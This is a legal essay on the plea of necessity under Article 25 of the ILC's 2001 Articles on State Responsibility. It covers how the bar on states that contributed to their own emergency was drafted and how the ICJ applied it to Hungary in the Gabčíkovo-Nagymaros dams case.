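# Self-created emergencies and the bar on pleading necessity in international law

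## The plea of necessity and the bar on states that contributed to the emergency

In a few situations, including necessity, a state may break an international obligation without incurring legal responsibility. A state that pleads necessity claims that breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of jurists, set out the modern rule in Article 25 of its 2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts.

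The plea is harder to justify when the state helped cause the peril. Suppose a country has promised by treaty to sell its neighbour a fixed quantity of grain every year. Over several good years, it sells its own reserves because storage is expensive. Then a drought ruins the harvest, and the government halts exports to feed its own people. The hunger is real and nobody caused the drought, but the reserves would have covered much of the shortfall. Under Article 25(2)(b), a state may not plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". Lawyers invoke this contribution bar in many kinds of disputes, and they have contested it most intensely in foreign investors' claims against Argentina after its 2001 financial crisis.

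### What a successful plea does

The Articles list six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness": necessity, consent, self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes in response to another state's breach), force majeure (an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes performance materially impossible) and distress (an official's breach of an obligation in order to save lives in his or her care). These circumstances justify or excuse a breach, much as a defence does in domestic law, so the state does not incur responsibility for it.

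The obligation itself survives. The ILC describes these circumstances as working "as a shield rather than a sword". A state can use them to resist a claim but not to end a treaty. The grain exporter would have to make partial deliveries if a middling harvest allowed them, and resume full deliveries once the emergency ended.

Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate others for their material losses. The ILC explained that without this possibility a state could shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent state. It declined to specify when compensation is due and left that to agreement between the states concerned. The exporter might therefore succeed on necessity and still have to pay something for the missing grain. If the plea fails, the exporter is responsible for a wrongful act, must stop any continuing breach, and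 owes full reparation for the injury.

### The conditions in Article 25

The ILC wrote the article in the negative: a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets the conditions. It chose this form because it feared abuse, and it had a notorious precedent in mind. When Germany occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg defended the invasion before the Reichstag with the phrase "necessity knows no law". Article 25 is an attempt to keep the plea while making that use of it impossible. Its conditions are these:

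- A grave and imminent peril must threaten an essential interest, and the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish that peril.
- The breach must be the only way to protect the interest, so that the plea fails if the state had another lawful option, even a costlier or less convenient one.
- The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the invoking state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
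- The obligation must not exclude the plea, whether in express words or by its evident purpose, as some humanitarian conventions on armed conflict do.
- The invoking state must not have contributed to the situation of necessity.

Article 26 also prevents any of the six circumstances from excusing the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of genocide or torture.

The conditions are cumulative, so a state that meets four but not the fifth cannot rely on necessity. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) said so in 1997, in the dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, and added that the invoking state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. Because one failed condition is enough to defeat a plea, a lost case may teach little about the others. If the grain exporter could have bought wheat abroad at three times the usual price, its plea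 fails on the "only way" condition, and the result does not depend on anything the tribunal says about the reserves.

The burden of proof normally falls on the invoking state. The Articles contain no rules of evidence, but the ILC set out the general position in its commentary. A claimant state must first establish responsibility by showing a breach attributable to the other state. The other state must then justify or excuse its conduct, and often only that state knows the relevant facts. This makes sense for the peril and for the alternatives that a government considered. It is harder to apply to contribution because, taken at face value, the rule requires the exporter to prove that nothing it did helped to bring about the shortage.

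Contribution also either defeats the plea entirely or leaves it intact. Paragraph 2 of Article 25 opens with "in any case", so a state that falls within it loses the plea however desperate its situation and however well it meets the other conditions. Under this text, a tribunal that thought the exporter one-third to blame for the shortage would still have to accept or reject the plea in full.

The ILC did provide for degrees of contribution elsewhere in the same Articles, in Article 39, which covers an injured party that helped to cause its own loss. Suppose the importing neighbour had ignored months of warnings and let its own stocks run down. If the exporter owes reparation, a tribunal must take the neighbour's "wilful or negligent" conduct into account when it fixes the amount, so the neighbour's carelessness reduces what it recovers. The rule on necessity provides no corresponding reduction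 for the state that pleads it, and does not mention wilfulness or negligence.

### How firmly the text binds

The exact words of Article 25 may matter less than this close reading assumes, because the Articles are not a treaty. Crawford, in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2002), describes them as the product of nearly forty years' work under five special rapporteurs, the members who lead the ILC's work on a subject. He was the last of the five. But in December 2001 the UN General Assembly only took note of the Articles and commended them to the attention of governments (Tams 2002). Article 25 therefore binds states generally only so far as it reflects customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding.

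The ICJ has held that the conditions reflect custom. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), finds little basis for that holding. In 1997 the ICJ cited no authority for it except the ILC's earlier draft, and did not examine what states had done or believed. In 2001 the ILC relied on the ICJ's statement to support the final version of Article 25. In 2004 the ICJ treated that article as custom, again without analysis. Sloane calls this circularity troubling, and argues that Article 25 is better understood as a proposal for developing the law than as a record of it.

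The older incidents that the ILC collected do not dispel the worry. In 1967 the British government bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters and was leaking oil towards the Cornish coast. No state protested, but Britain offered no legal justification for the bombing. The episode therefore shows that other governments tolerated an emergency measure, but it reveals little about which rule they thought applied. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, the tribunal doubted that the excuse existed and called the ILC's draft "controversial".

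Tribunals have mostly applied Article 25 as if it were binding legislation, and in practice a state in difficulty has to take account of its wording. But if the article is only evidence of custom, a tribunal interpreting the word "contributed" should ask what states have accepted about self-inflicted emergencies, rather than rely on the word's dictionary meaning.

### Profiting from one's own wrong

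Lawyers usually justify the bar with an old maxim that no one may profit from their own wrong. Its standard statement in international law comes from the *Case Concerning the Factory at Chorzow* (1927), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. Germany was claiming an indemnity from Poland for two companies that had lost a factory in Upper Silesia. Poland objected that the court had no jurisdiction, partly because the companies should have sought redress before other tribunals. The court answered with the general principle that one party cannot object to another's failure to perform an obligation or use a remedy if the first party's own illegal act prevented the other from doing so.

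This only partly explains the contribution bar. The 1927 principle concerns a party that prevents its opponent from acting and then complains of the inaction, whereas a state that pleads necessity is explaining its own breach. More importantly, the 1927 principle requires an illegal act, while Article 25(2)(b) uses the word "contributed" without adding "wrongfully". The grain exporter broke no rule when it sold its reserves, so under the maxim it has no wrong to profit from, but it still contributed to the shortage on the ordinary meaning of the clause.

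One can try to close the gap by extending "wrong" to include imprudence towards a treaty partner. It is reasonable to want the rule to cover such imprudence, but this reading turns the bar into a test of fault, and the clause mentions neither fault nor illegality.

The ILC barred a state from pleading necessity if it has "contributed" to the situation, although narrower wording was available. Under Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not rely on the impossibility of performing a treaty if the impossibility results from its own breach of an obligation, which is close to a pure statement of the maxim. For force majeure and distress, the ILC excluded the defence only where the situation is "due" to the conduct of the invoking state, alone or in combination with other factors.

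In its commentary, the ILC discussed the maxim in the introduction to the six circumstances, citing the *Chorzów* judgment, and classed the maxim as a general principle rather than a separate circumstance. It gave a different reason for the categorical wording of the contribution bar, saying that necessity "needs to be more narrowly confined" than the other two defences. That reason concerns abuse, so it supports a strict rule even against a state that did nothing wrong. A reader who starts from the maxim will therefore tend to make the bar narrower than one who starts from the fear of abuse like that of 1914.

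### Three open questions

The clause sets no threshold for how much a state must have contributed to the emergency. On what may be called the any-cause reading, any causal contribution therefore triggers the bar, even if the lost reserves would have covered only a tenth of the shortfall. The ILC took a milder view in its commentary, requiring a contribution that is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". This substantial-contribution test is not in the article itself, and the commentary on the clause gives no measure of what is substantial.

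The bar might also depend on fault. Under a fault test, it would apply only if the state intended the emergency, foresaw it or should have foreseen it. The exporter would keep its plea if it sold its reserves on the best available forecasts and no competent adviser would have told it to do otherwise. The ILC's commentary on force majeure offers some support by analogy, since it expressly allows that plea for a state that contributed unwittingly, in good faith, through something that "in hindsight, might have been done differently". The ILC wrote no such sentence about necessity. It wanted necessity to be the narrower defence, so the omission was probably deliberate, but this is weak evidence for denying an innocent state its only defence.

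Article 25 sets no limit on how far back a tribunal may look for a state's contribution to an emergency. The exporter's government might have sold the reserves the previous spring, or a different government might have closed the public granaries thirty years earlier, but the state is the same legal person throughout. The search for contributions need never stop, because most shortages, financial crises and epidemics have some root in past policy. The ILC conceded as much about distress, observing that in many cases the invoking state "may well have contributed, even if indirectly". Omissions make the problem worse. In the Danube case, the ICJ held that Hungary had helped to bring about the alleged emergency "by act or omission", and an omission can be very hard to date. A government that never builds granaries, for example, contributes to the next famine in every year that it puts the matter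 off.

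## How the contribution clause was worded, 1980 to 2001

In 1980 Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who drafted the article on necessity, proposed that a state should lose the plea if the situation was "caused by the State". The ILC changed "caused" to "contributed" that same year. It kept the new verb through a second round of drafting that ended in 2001, although by then one of the two reasons for choosing it had disappeared.

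### From "caused by" to "contributed to"

ILC members debated Ago's clause, paragraph 2 of draft Article 33, in June 1980. At least three of them wanted a different verb, and the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980) records two reasons for the change. The first was consistency with the articles on force majeure and distress, which the ILC had already adopted and which both withheld the defence from a state that "has contributed" to the situation. Senjin Tsuruoka of Japan wanted the three clauses to match, in English and in French. The second reason was that, as one member argued, "contributed" would cover states that "failed to take steps to prevent the particular situation from arising".

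A failure to act can be a cause, so covering omissions did not obviously require a new verb. But an omission nearly always acts together with another cause. If a government ignores a weak dam and heavy rain then breaks it, many people would say that the rain was the cause and the neglect made matters worse. Under Ago's wording, the government's lawyers could have credibly argued that the rain caused the emergency. "Contributed" closes off that argument, because the neglect need only be one factor among several. Unfortunately, the verb does not distinguish a decisive factor from a trivial one.

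Ago replied to the debate on 24 June and left the choice of wording to the Drafting Committee, the smaller group of members that settles the text of articles. He said that "contribute" had the advantage of appearing in the other articles but might make this one "somewhat strict". His example was a state that had fallen into extreme danger partly through "too lax a financial policy". Such a state, he said, had contributed to its situation but had not really caused it, and he asked whether it was fair to allow it no excuse at all. Nobody answered before the ILC sent the article to the Drafting Committee at the end of the meeting.

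Members were very concerned about debt. The chairman, Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, feared that a plea of economic necessity could undermine treaties on financial matters. Ago answered worries about defaulting debtors by saying that unwillingness to pay would never be enough, because the state had to be in extreme peril. His answer deals with a state that pretends to be in peril, but not with one whose peril is real and partly of its own making, as investors would later say of Argentina.

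Pinto also asked for "contributed to". This is a little surprising, because he had traced the plea to a Roman-law defence that turned on fault. Under that defence, someone who had done no more than a reasonable man would have done owed nothing for the harm. Pinto wanted a standard of reasonableness in the new article as well, but only for the state's judgement that a grave and imminent peril existed, not for how the peril came about.

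Ago's question about fairness would have mattered less if necessity had been a partial defence. Nikolai Ushakov of the Soviet Union had suggested treating it as an extenuating circumstance. Sompong Sucharitkul of Thailand took much the same view two weeks later, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1628th meeting* (1980). He thought that, in general, necessity could make the consequences of a wrongful act less serious but could not remove its wrongfulness. A tribunal taking that approach could have given the lax debtor some credit for its predicament and held it responsible for the rest. The Commission made necessity a complete defence instead, so the choice of verb could determine whether a state that contributed to its emergency lost the whole defence.

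### The questions raised in the General Assembly

Draft Article 33 went to governments with the new verb in paragraph 2(c). The United States delegate, Robert Rosenstock, responded on 17 November 1980 in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee, where governments comment on the ILC's work. The General Assembly's *Summary record of the 51st meeting* (1980) reports that he agreed the articles should cover necessity but suggested further thought about cases in which the invoking state's contribution "had been relatively minor". He also wondered what would happen if the injured state had itself contributed to the emergency.

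Rosenstock thought that the common-law concept of contributory negligence, which applies when an injured person's own carelessness helped cause the injury, might help by analogy. In its older form, it defeated the person's claim entirely, however small their share of the blame, much like the contribution bar. Many common-law jurisdictions had replaced that rule with one that reduces damages in proportion to fault. The analogy could therefore support either an absolute bar or a sliding scale, and Rosenstock did not say which he had in mind. He added that the answer might lie in having the ICJ settle disputes, which would in effect leave questions of degree to judges.

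The British delegate, Ian Sinclair, spoke next and did not mention the contribution clause. He welcomed the article's negative form as a guard against abuse and thought the ILC had struck the right balance between the two states' interests. But he doubted whether necessity should always remove wrongfulness entirely. He pointed out that in the ILC's own examples of unpaid debts, the plea could at most have suspended the duty to pay.

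Article 39 of the final text gave a partial answer to Rosenstock's question about the injured state. But a tribunal applies the article to reduce reparation only after finding the invoking state responsible. A state might, for example, break a treaty to cope with a flood after its upstream neighbour cleared the forests that used to slow the river. If the state's own neglect also contributed, it loses the plea whatever the neighbour did, and the neighbour's conduct can only reduce the reparation the state owes.

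His question about minor contributions went unanswered for nearly nineteen years. Governments commented little on the necessity article during that time, although members had considered it one of the most controversial in the draft.

### The second reading

James Crawford, by then the special rapporteur, reopened the subject on 15 June 1999 by objecting to the contribution clause in the force majeure article. He said the exclusion was "unduly broad" because states often contribute to a situation of impossibility "simply as part of a chain of events", without necessarily acting unlawfully. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), he proposed a narrower version based on Article 61 of the Vienna Convention, under which the test is whether the state's own breach produced the impossibility.

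This objection applies at least as well to necessity. A currency collapse or a food shortage usually has a longer chain of events behind it than a storm at sea. Yet Crawford wanted to keep the necessity article almost unchanged. The ICJ had applied it two years earlier in the dispute over the Danube dams, and he thought it unwise to delete an article that the court had endorsed. Only the United Kingdom had asked for deletion. Crawford also placed necessity "at the outer edge of the tolerance of international law for wrongful conduct", which was one of his reasons for not loosening the article to allow for scientific uncertainty. These are reasons to keep the article and keep it strict, but they are not reasons why a chain of events should count against a state that pleads necessity when it would not count against one that pleads force majeure.

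Another remark Crawford made that day gives weak support to a fault test. While arguing that a state should pay compensation even when its plea succeeds, he observed that cases of necessity were by definition "not the fault of any party". Supporters of the test might infer that the bar exists to deny the plea to states that were at fault, and that a blameless contributor should keep it. But Crawford was explaining who should bear a loss, not interpreting the contribution clause.

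Five weeks later Enrique Candioti, who chaired the Drafting Committee, presented its revised articles. His explanations, in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999), are the fullest account of why the three clauses came to be worded differently. For force majeure, the committee replaced "contributed" with "results", which set a higher threshold. A state that had "unwittingly contributed" to the event could now rely on the defence, and would lose it only if its role was substantial. The committee also deleted "wrongful". Candioti said the state's conduct did not have to be unlawful to bar the defence, so long as it was directly linked to the event. The committee changed the distress clause in the same way and for the same reasons.

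The committee left "contributed" in the necessity clause. In 1980 members had wanted the verb partly because the force majeure and distress articles used it. Both articles had since dropped it, so consistency was now a reason to remove it from the necessity clause too. Candioti acknowledged the mismatch but said it was justified because force majeure was rarer than necessity and the committee believed that necessity should have a narrow scope.

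The necessity clause had barred a state from pleading necessity if it had contributed "materially" to the situation. In a change that bears directly on Rosenstock's question, the committee deleted "materially" on the understanding that the commentary would require the contribution to be "serious and substantial".

As Candioti explained, the committee removed the threshold word from the article but expressly kept the idea, and it never suggested that a trivial contribution should defeat the plea. This makes it hard to use the ILC's deletion as support for the any-cause reading. A lawyer who favours that reading can still argue that states and tribunals work mainly from the article, so a threshold the drafters thought important enough to agree on would have been safer there. The record gives no separate reason for moving it.

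### The final text and paragraph 20

The International Law Commission (ILC) adopted its final version in 2001 and published it in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The final version replaced "results from" with "due to". Under Article 23(2)(a), a state cannot plead force majeure if the situation is "due, either alone or in combination with other factors, to the conduct" of that state. Article 24(2)(a) uses the same formula for distress. To bar a plea of necessity under Article 25(2)(b), it is enough that the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". This clause was paragraph 2(c) until the ILC moved the rule on peremptory norms into a separate article.

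The ILC put the substantial-contribution test ("sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral") in paragraph 20 of the commentary on Article 25, after citing the Danube judgment. The test does not use "serious", the word the Drafting Committee had promised in 1999. "Serious" might have let a tribunal consider how blameworthy the state's conduct was as well as how large its effects were, whereas "substantial" more naturally refers to size. The ILC did not explain the change, so it may not have meant to reject fault, but the phrase it adopted offers little support for a fault test.

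The phrase also leaves the measure of "substantial" to judgement, and the tribunals that heard investors' claims against Argentina duly disagreed about it.

The ILC said it chose the more categorical wording because necessity needs narrower limits, which comes close to restating the decision. Candioti's point about frequency adds to this, because a defence that states can invoke more often gives them more chances to abuse it. A better reason would be that necessity involves a choice. Force majeure makes performance materially impossible, whereas a state that pleads necessity could have complied and decided not to. It is therefore reasonable to look harder at how it came to face that decision.

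The case for treating distress more leniently is weaker. The ILC's commentary gives priority to saving lives, which is a good reason not to punish a ship's captain for his government's poor maintenance. But a government that pleads necessity may be trying to save many more lives. Distress covers only people in the acting official's care, so a government that halts food exports during a famine has to plead necessity, which has the stricter contribution clause.

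The two formulas are also closer than the ILC's explanations suggest. Candioti said that a state loses force majeure only if its role was substantial, and paragraph 20 says nearly the same about necessity. The difference has to come from the words "due to" in the force majeure clause, not from "in combination with other factors", since anything that contributes to an event does so in combination with other factors. The most natural reading is that an emergency is due to a state's conduct if it would not have arisen without that conduct, whereas a state can contribute substantially to an emergency that would have happened anyway.

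### One flood under four wordings

A hypothetical case shows how much the clause's wording matters. A state neglects the dykes along a border river for ten years to save money. Record rain then threatens a city of 300,000 people. The government opens a sluice and floods a neighbouring state's farmland, which it had promised by treaty never to do. In this example, the state meets every other condition of Article 25.

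Engineers might later find that the neglect had a slight effect, adding 2 per cent to the water that threatened the city. They might find that it had a large effect, adding a third, but that the city would have been in grave danger even with sound dykes. Or they might find that it was decisive, because sound dykes would have held and prevented the emergency. The table applies each wording to these findings as if it were the test for necessity.

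| Wording | Slight effect | Large effect | Decisive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Caused by" (Ago, 1980) | Plea survives | Plea probably survives | Arguable |
| "Contributed to" (Article 25, read literally) | Plea fails | Plea fails | Plea fails |
| "Substantially contributed" (2001 commentary) | Plea survives | Plea probably fails | Plea fails |
| "Due to", alone or with other factors (Articles 23 and 24) | Plea survives | Plea probably survives | Plea fails |

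If a state contributed only slightly to the emergency, Article 25(2)(b) bars it from pleading necessity, but paragraph 20 of the commentary does not. Rosenstock was worried about this situation, and a tribunal that reads the article without paragraph 20 will rule against the state.

When the effect of the neglect is large, "substantially contributed" and "due to" give different results. A third of the water is hardly incidental or peripheral, so under the commentary the state probably loses its plea. But the government would have had to open the sluice even if it had fully funded the dykes, so it is hard to say that the emergency was due to its neglect. The extra water did make the emergency worse and probably increased the damage to the neighbouring state. That is a good reason to make the government pay for the extra damage, but a weaker reason to treat the whole release of water as wrongful,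 which is what happens when the plea fails.

If the state's neglect had a decisive effect on the flood, only Ago's wording, "caused by", leaves real doubt about whether the state can plead necessity. The state could argue that the rain caused the flood, and its neighbour could argue that the neglect did. The members who asked for "contributed" so that the clause would cover failures of prevention were right that "caused by" left room for this dispute. But "due to, alone or in combination with other factors" would also have settled it, without barring the plea for a state whose neglect made little difference.

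None of the four wordings mentions blame, which might matter if the facts were different. Suppose the state had maintained its dykes conscientiously, but they failed because of a flaw in the original clay that no inspection could have found, and sound dykes would have held. The state's contribution would then be substantial, so it would lose the plea under the commentary's test even though it did nothing a careful government would have avoided. It would have a better chance under the force majeure formula, because Candioti said the new wording would protect a state that had contributed unwittingly. He did not say whether this protection extends to an unwitting contribution that turned out to be decisive.

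The same flood also shows how the actual articles on force majeure and necessity differ. In the earlier case where neglect of the dykes had a large effect, the government might hesitate until the river bursts through at a point where sound dykes would also have failed. The water would then flood the neighbour's land without anyone opening a sluice. The state would plead force majeure, and its neglect would probably not defeat that plea, because it did not cause the burst. If the government had opened the sluice an hour earlier to save the city, it would have had to plead necessity, and the same neglect would probably have defeated that plea.

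## Hungary and the Danube dams, 1977 to 1997

In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam that it had promised by treaty to build. The danger it cited would have come from the dam itself, which Hungary had helped to plan. The court rejected the plea because it found no established and imminent peril and thought Hungary had other ways to protect itself. It added that Hungary had in any case contributed to the situation, though its reasons for saying so are hard to identify.

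### From joint project to abandonment

On 16 September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build two linked systems of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. The larger, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, would have a 720-megawatt power station on a canal beside the river. The smaller, at Nagymaros in Hungary, would produce up to 158 megawatts. The two states were to share the costs, the electricity and the ownership of the main works equally. They also agreed, in Articles 15, 19 and 20, to protect water quality, nature and fishing.

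The engineers designed Gabčíkovo to run in "peak mode". A reservoir of 60 square kilometres at Dunakiliti would hold back the river for much of the day, and the plant would release the water when demand for electricity was highest. Nagymaros, about 120 kilometres downstream, was meant mainly to even out the surges. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, traces the plan to the 1960s, when the Soviet Union and Comecon, the socialist states' economic organisation, were pressing for it. He was one of Hungary's counsel and writes openly as a partisan.

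Both governments carried out many scientific and technical studies before they signed. *Separate Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1997) recalled that both had recognised that altering the river would affect the environment, in some ways for the worse. Work began in 1978. Hungary first raised environmental concerns with its partner in 1981, according to Nagy. In 1983 it asked to slow the works, mainly to save money and secondarily for ecological reasons, and the two states postponed completion by four years.

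At Hungary's request, a protocol of 6 February 1989 brought completion of the works forward by 15 months, to 1994. But on 13 May, after intense criticism at home, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros while experts studied the risks. In early June Hungarian officials promised to finish the Gabčíkovo sector on time, but six weeks later the government also suspended preparations for closing the riverbed at Dunakiliti. On 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros.

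By that spring builders had finished 85 per cent of the Gabčíkovo dam and 90 per cent of the dam at Dunakiliti. At Nagymaros they had put up dykes and a coffer-dam, a temporary enclosure to keep the site dry, but had not started on the dam itself. Czechoslovakia offered to limit or give up peak operation and return to the 1983 timetable if Hungary resumed work at Dunakiliti. The return to that timetable would have given Hungary another 15 months to study Nagymaros. The talks failed. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated, and that October Czechoslovakia used a new dam on its own territory to divert most of the Danube into the canal. Slovakia took over the project when Czechoslovakia split up, and in 1993 it agreed with Hungary to put the dispute before the court.

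### Why the plea had already failed

The court readily accepted that the region's natural environment was an essential interest of Hungary, but it was not persuaded of the peril. It held that serious uncertainty was not enough, although a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. In June 1989 Hungary's Academy of Sciences had called the risk unacceptable while admitting that the harm might not follow. The danger from the reservoir above Nagymaros depended on how much the system ran in peak mode, and the two states had not yet settled the operating rules. The danger to Budapest was more pressing, because the dam might have eroded the riverbed beside wells that supplied two-thirds of the city's drinking water. But dredging had already deepened the river there, and Hungary could have tipped gravel into it or purified river water, at greater cost. Around Gabčíkovo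 any harm would have come slowly, and Hungary could have used the Dunakiliti dam, on its own territory, to send more water down the old channel.

Herczegh (1997), the court's Hungarian judge, disagreed with nearly all of this in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*. He thought the erosion was certain, because dams upstream in Austria had already reduced the river's sediment and lowered its bed near Bratislava. He also doubted that anyone could keep 70 kilometres of river supplied with gravel. If he was right, a state of necessity did exist at Nagymaros, and Hungary's plea might have depended on whether Hungary had helped bring it about.

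### The argument of paragraph 57

In paragraph 57, the International Court of Justice first repeated that the perils were neither established nor imminent and that Hungary had other ways to respond. Either finding was enough to defeat the plea of necessity. The Court then considered Hungary's own conduct.

The court noted that Hungary had chosen to conclude the treaty and, whatever the politics of 1977, had treated it as valid until 1992. Both states had made many studies beforehand, so Hungary was "presumably aware of the situation as then known". Hungary objected that those studies were inadequate and that nobody at the time could have fully evaluated the ecological effects. The court answered that the need to protect the environment "had not escaped the parties", as Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the treaty showed.

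The court then looked at Hungary's conduct after 1977. In 1983, Hungary asked for the work to be slowed. In 1989, when by its own account the science had advanced significantly, it asked for the work to be sped up, then stopped work three months later. The court inferred "from all these elements" that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, "as it had helped, by act or omission to bring it about".

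The court had just held that no state of necessity existed, so its finding on who would have been to blame for one was an alternative ground. Courts often give such grounds, and this one still has some authority, particularly since the court had said that the contribution condition reflects customary law. But the result did not depend on it, and the reasoning seems to reflect that. The judges listed several facts about Hungary and drew a conclusion from all of them together, without identifying a specific act or omission or explaining how it had produced the peril.

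The votes do not show how many judges agreed with the second half of paragraph 57, because a judge could find that Hungary had no right to stop work without accepting anything in that passage. Parra-Aranguren voted with the majority on everything except Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river, but wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* (1997) that he did not share every part of the majority's reasoning.

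### Did Hungary cause the peril?

The facts the court cited could support three different complaints: that Hungary caused the peril, that it knowingly accepted the risk, or that it behaved inconsistently. Only causing the peril is clearly contributing to it in the ordinary sense.

Hungary was a cause because there would have been no project without its signature. It was an equal partner in the design and the costs, so its share would count as substantial on any measure. The case therefore does not help in choosing between the any-cause reading and the substantial-contribution test, and the court did not say how large a contribution must be. The ILC adopted the substantial-contribution test four years later under Crawford, who had been one of Hungary's counsel at The Hague.

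If signing the treaty counts as contributing to the danger, however, necessity could never excuse a state from a treaty whose performance turns out to be dangerous, because every such state consented to the treaty. Suppose two countries agree to spray a pesticide along their border, and ten years later chemists discover that it is poisoning the wells. A country that stopped spraying would break the treaty, and it could not plead necessity because it had helped to create the danger by agreeing to spray. I doubt that anyone drafting the clause wanted that result.

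One might reply that a situation of necessity is a clash between a peril and an obligation, so a state can contribute to it by taking on the obligation. This partly explains the court's interest in the February 1989 protocol. The earlier completion date would not have made the dam erode the riverbed any faster, but it left Hungary less time to find out whether the dam was safe. The reply does not help with the pesticide case, however, because the country that agreed to spray also took on the obligation.

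The court had better evidence of a physical contribution to the peril but did not use it here. It noted that dredging for building materials before 1980 had deepened the river near Szentendre, the island where many of Budapest's wells are, but only to show that the peril did not arise entirely from the project. Herczegh linked the damage there to dredging that the treaty required, which ended in 1980 after the city's water services raised the alarm. On either account, dredging in Hungary's own stretch of the river had harmed the water supply that Hungary later said it was protecting.

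Herczegh called the court's finding that Hungary had contributed to the state of necessity "surprising" because, he said, it implied that Hungary should have finished the dam, in which case Hungary alone would have caused the disaster that followed. This is not quite fair to the court. The bar concerns what a state did before it pleaded necessity, and a state that loses the plea can still stop and accept responsibility for the breach. Hungary had already conceded that it would owe its partner compensation even if the plea succeeded. In the same passage, Herczegh said the state of necessity already existed because of "the start of the works". Hungary had started those works together with Czechoslovakia, so he came close to supplying the causal link that the court had left out.

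Still, his objection points to an unusual feature of the case. Unlike a government that has sold its grain reserves before a failed harvest, Hungary could undo most of its contribution at Nagymaros by breaching the treaty and not building the dam. A strict bar treats a state that backs out of its own mistake the same as a state that exploits one. But Czechoslovakia had spent years building its side of the project, and Koroma put the losses from leaving the system unused at some $2.5 billion. That seems to me a strong reason to make Hungary pay, but it does not show whether Hungary caused the peril.

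### Accepting a risk and changing one's mind

The evidence in paragraph 57 fits the second complaint better, because the studies, the environmental articles and the presumption of awareness all concern what Hungary knew when it signed. Bedjaoui (1997) took a similar view of the science in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bedjaoui*. In his account, environmental damage was a known factor both before and after 1977, but the explanation of the damage and the technical means of limiting it had progressed since then.

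But accepting a risk is different from causing the harm. Someone who knowingly buys a house on a flood plain accepts the risk of a flood but does not cause it. The ILC drew this distinction in its 2001 article on force majeure, which has a separate clause denying the defence to a state that "has assumed the risk" of the situation. The necessity article has no such clause. The word "contributed" arguably covers accepting a risk as well as causing the harm, but the court did not make that argument, and the draft it was applying gave it no particular reason to assume so.

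The evidence of what Hungary knew is also rather general. The treaty's promise to protect nature shows that the parties understood that dams can harm rivers, but not that they foresaw a threat to Budapest's water supply. Herczegh conceded that the planners had some idea of the risks of peak operation. He wrote that they had "minimized" these risks while reasoning within the science of the 1960s and 1970s. His example was the plan to leave only 50 cubic metres of water per second in the old channel from March to November, which he thought ignored the most basic ecological considerations. He meant this as a criticism of the project, but Hungary had helped plan it, and if the risk was that obvious, Hungary was careless to accept it.

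The court's "even if" finding raises a further difficulty. It assumes that scientists had established the peril by 1989, although the court's main finding was that the risks were then still too uncertain to amount to one. Scientists would presumably have established it using knowledge that nobody had in 1977. If so, Hungary accepted a vague risk when it signed the treaty and faced a proven one twelve years later. A tribunal applying a fault test would ask whether a careful government would have seen the danger at the time of signing. The court came close to this question when Hungary complained about the early studies, but answered it by citing three articles of the treaty.

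Paragraph 57 nevertheless gives the fault test some support. The court considered what Hungary knew and remarked that Hungary had sped up the works after the science had improved. These facts matter only if the bar depends at least partly on blame, rather than on causal contribution alone. The support is modest, because the court never said that knowledge was required, and judges often mention facts that make a result look fairer.

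The third complaint, inconsistency, has the weakest connection with contribution, because none of the decisions involved eroded the riverbed. Slowing the works in 1983 cannot have made the danger worse. The acceleration of 1989 lasted about three months, after which Nagymaros still had no dam. Hungary even finished its section of the canal on Czechoslovak territory in 1991. According to Herczegh, it did so because it saw no environmental threat in that part of the project.

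Hungary's changes of course suggest that in February 1989 its government either did not believe in the peril or was prepared to build regardless. That is a good reason to doubt its claim, a few months later, that it had no choice. The inconsistency might also support an argument from estoppel, the rule that holds a state to a position on which another state has relied, but the court made no finding that Czechoslovakia had relied on the February protocol. The court treated the inconsistency as part of Hungary's contribution to the emergency, whereas a stricter analysis would have used it to test whether the peril was real.

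### The early studies and the change of regime

Hungary's complaint about the early studies was risky because it had carried out some of them itself. Slovakia maintained that each state was responsible for environmental research on the works in its own territory, which would have made Hungary responsible for studying Nagymaros. Hungary's Academy of Sciences reported in June 1989 that nobody had properly taken the environmental effects into account throughout design and construction. The court quoted the report to show how uncertain the peril was. It could equally have used the report to identify the missing "omission", which was Hungary's failure to find out what the dams would do before it promised to build them.

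That would have been a better argument than the one the court gave, but it is incomplete. The missing study contributed to the emergency only if a proper study would have revealed the danger and Hungary would then have refused to sign, or would have signed a different treaty. Nobody established this, and given the pressure from Moscow that Nagy describes, it is far from obvious that a Hungarian government of the 1970s would have refused.

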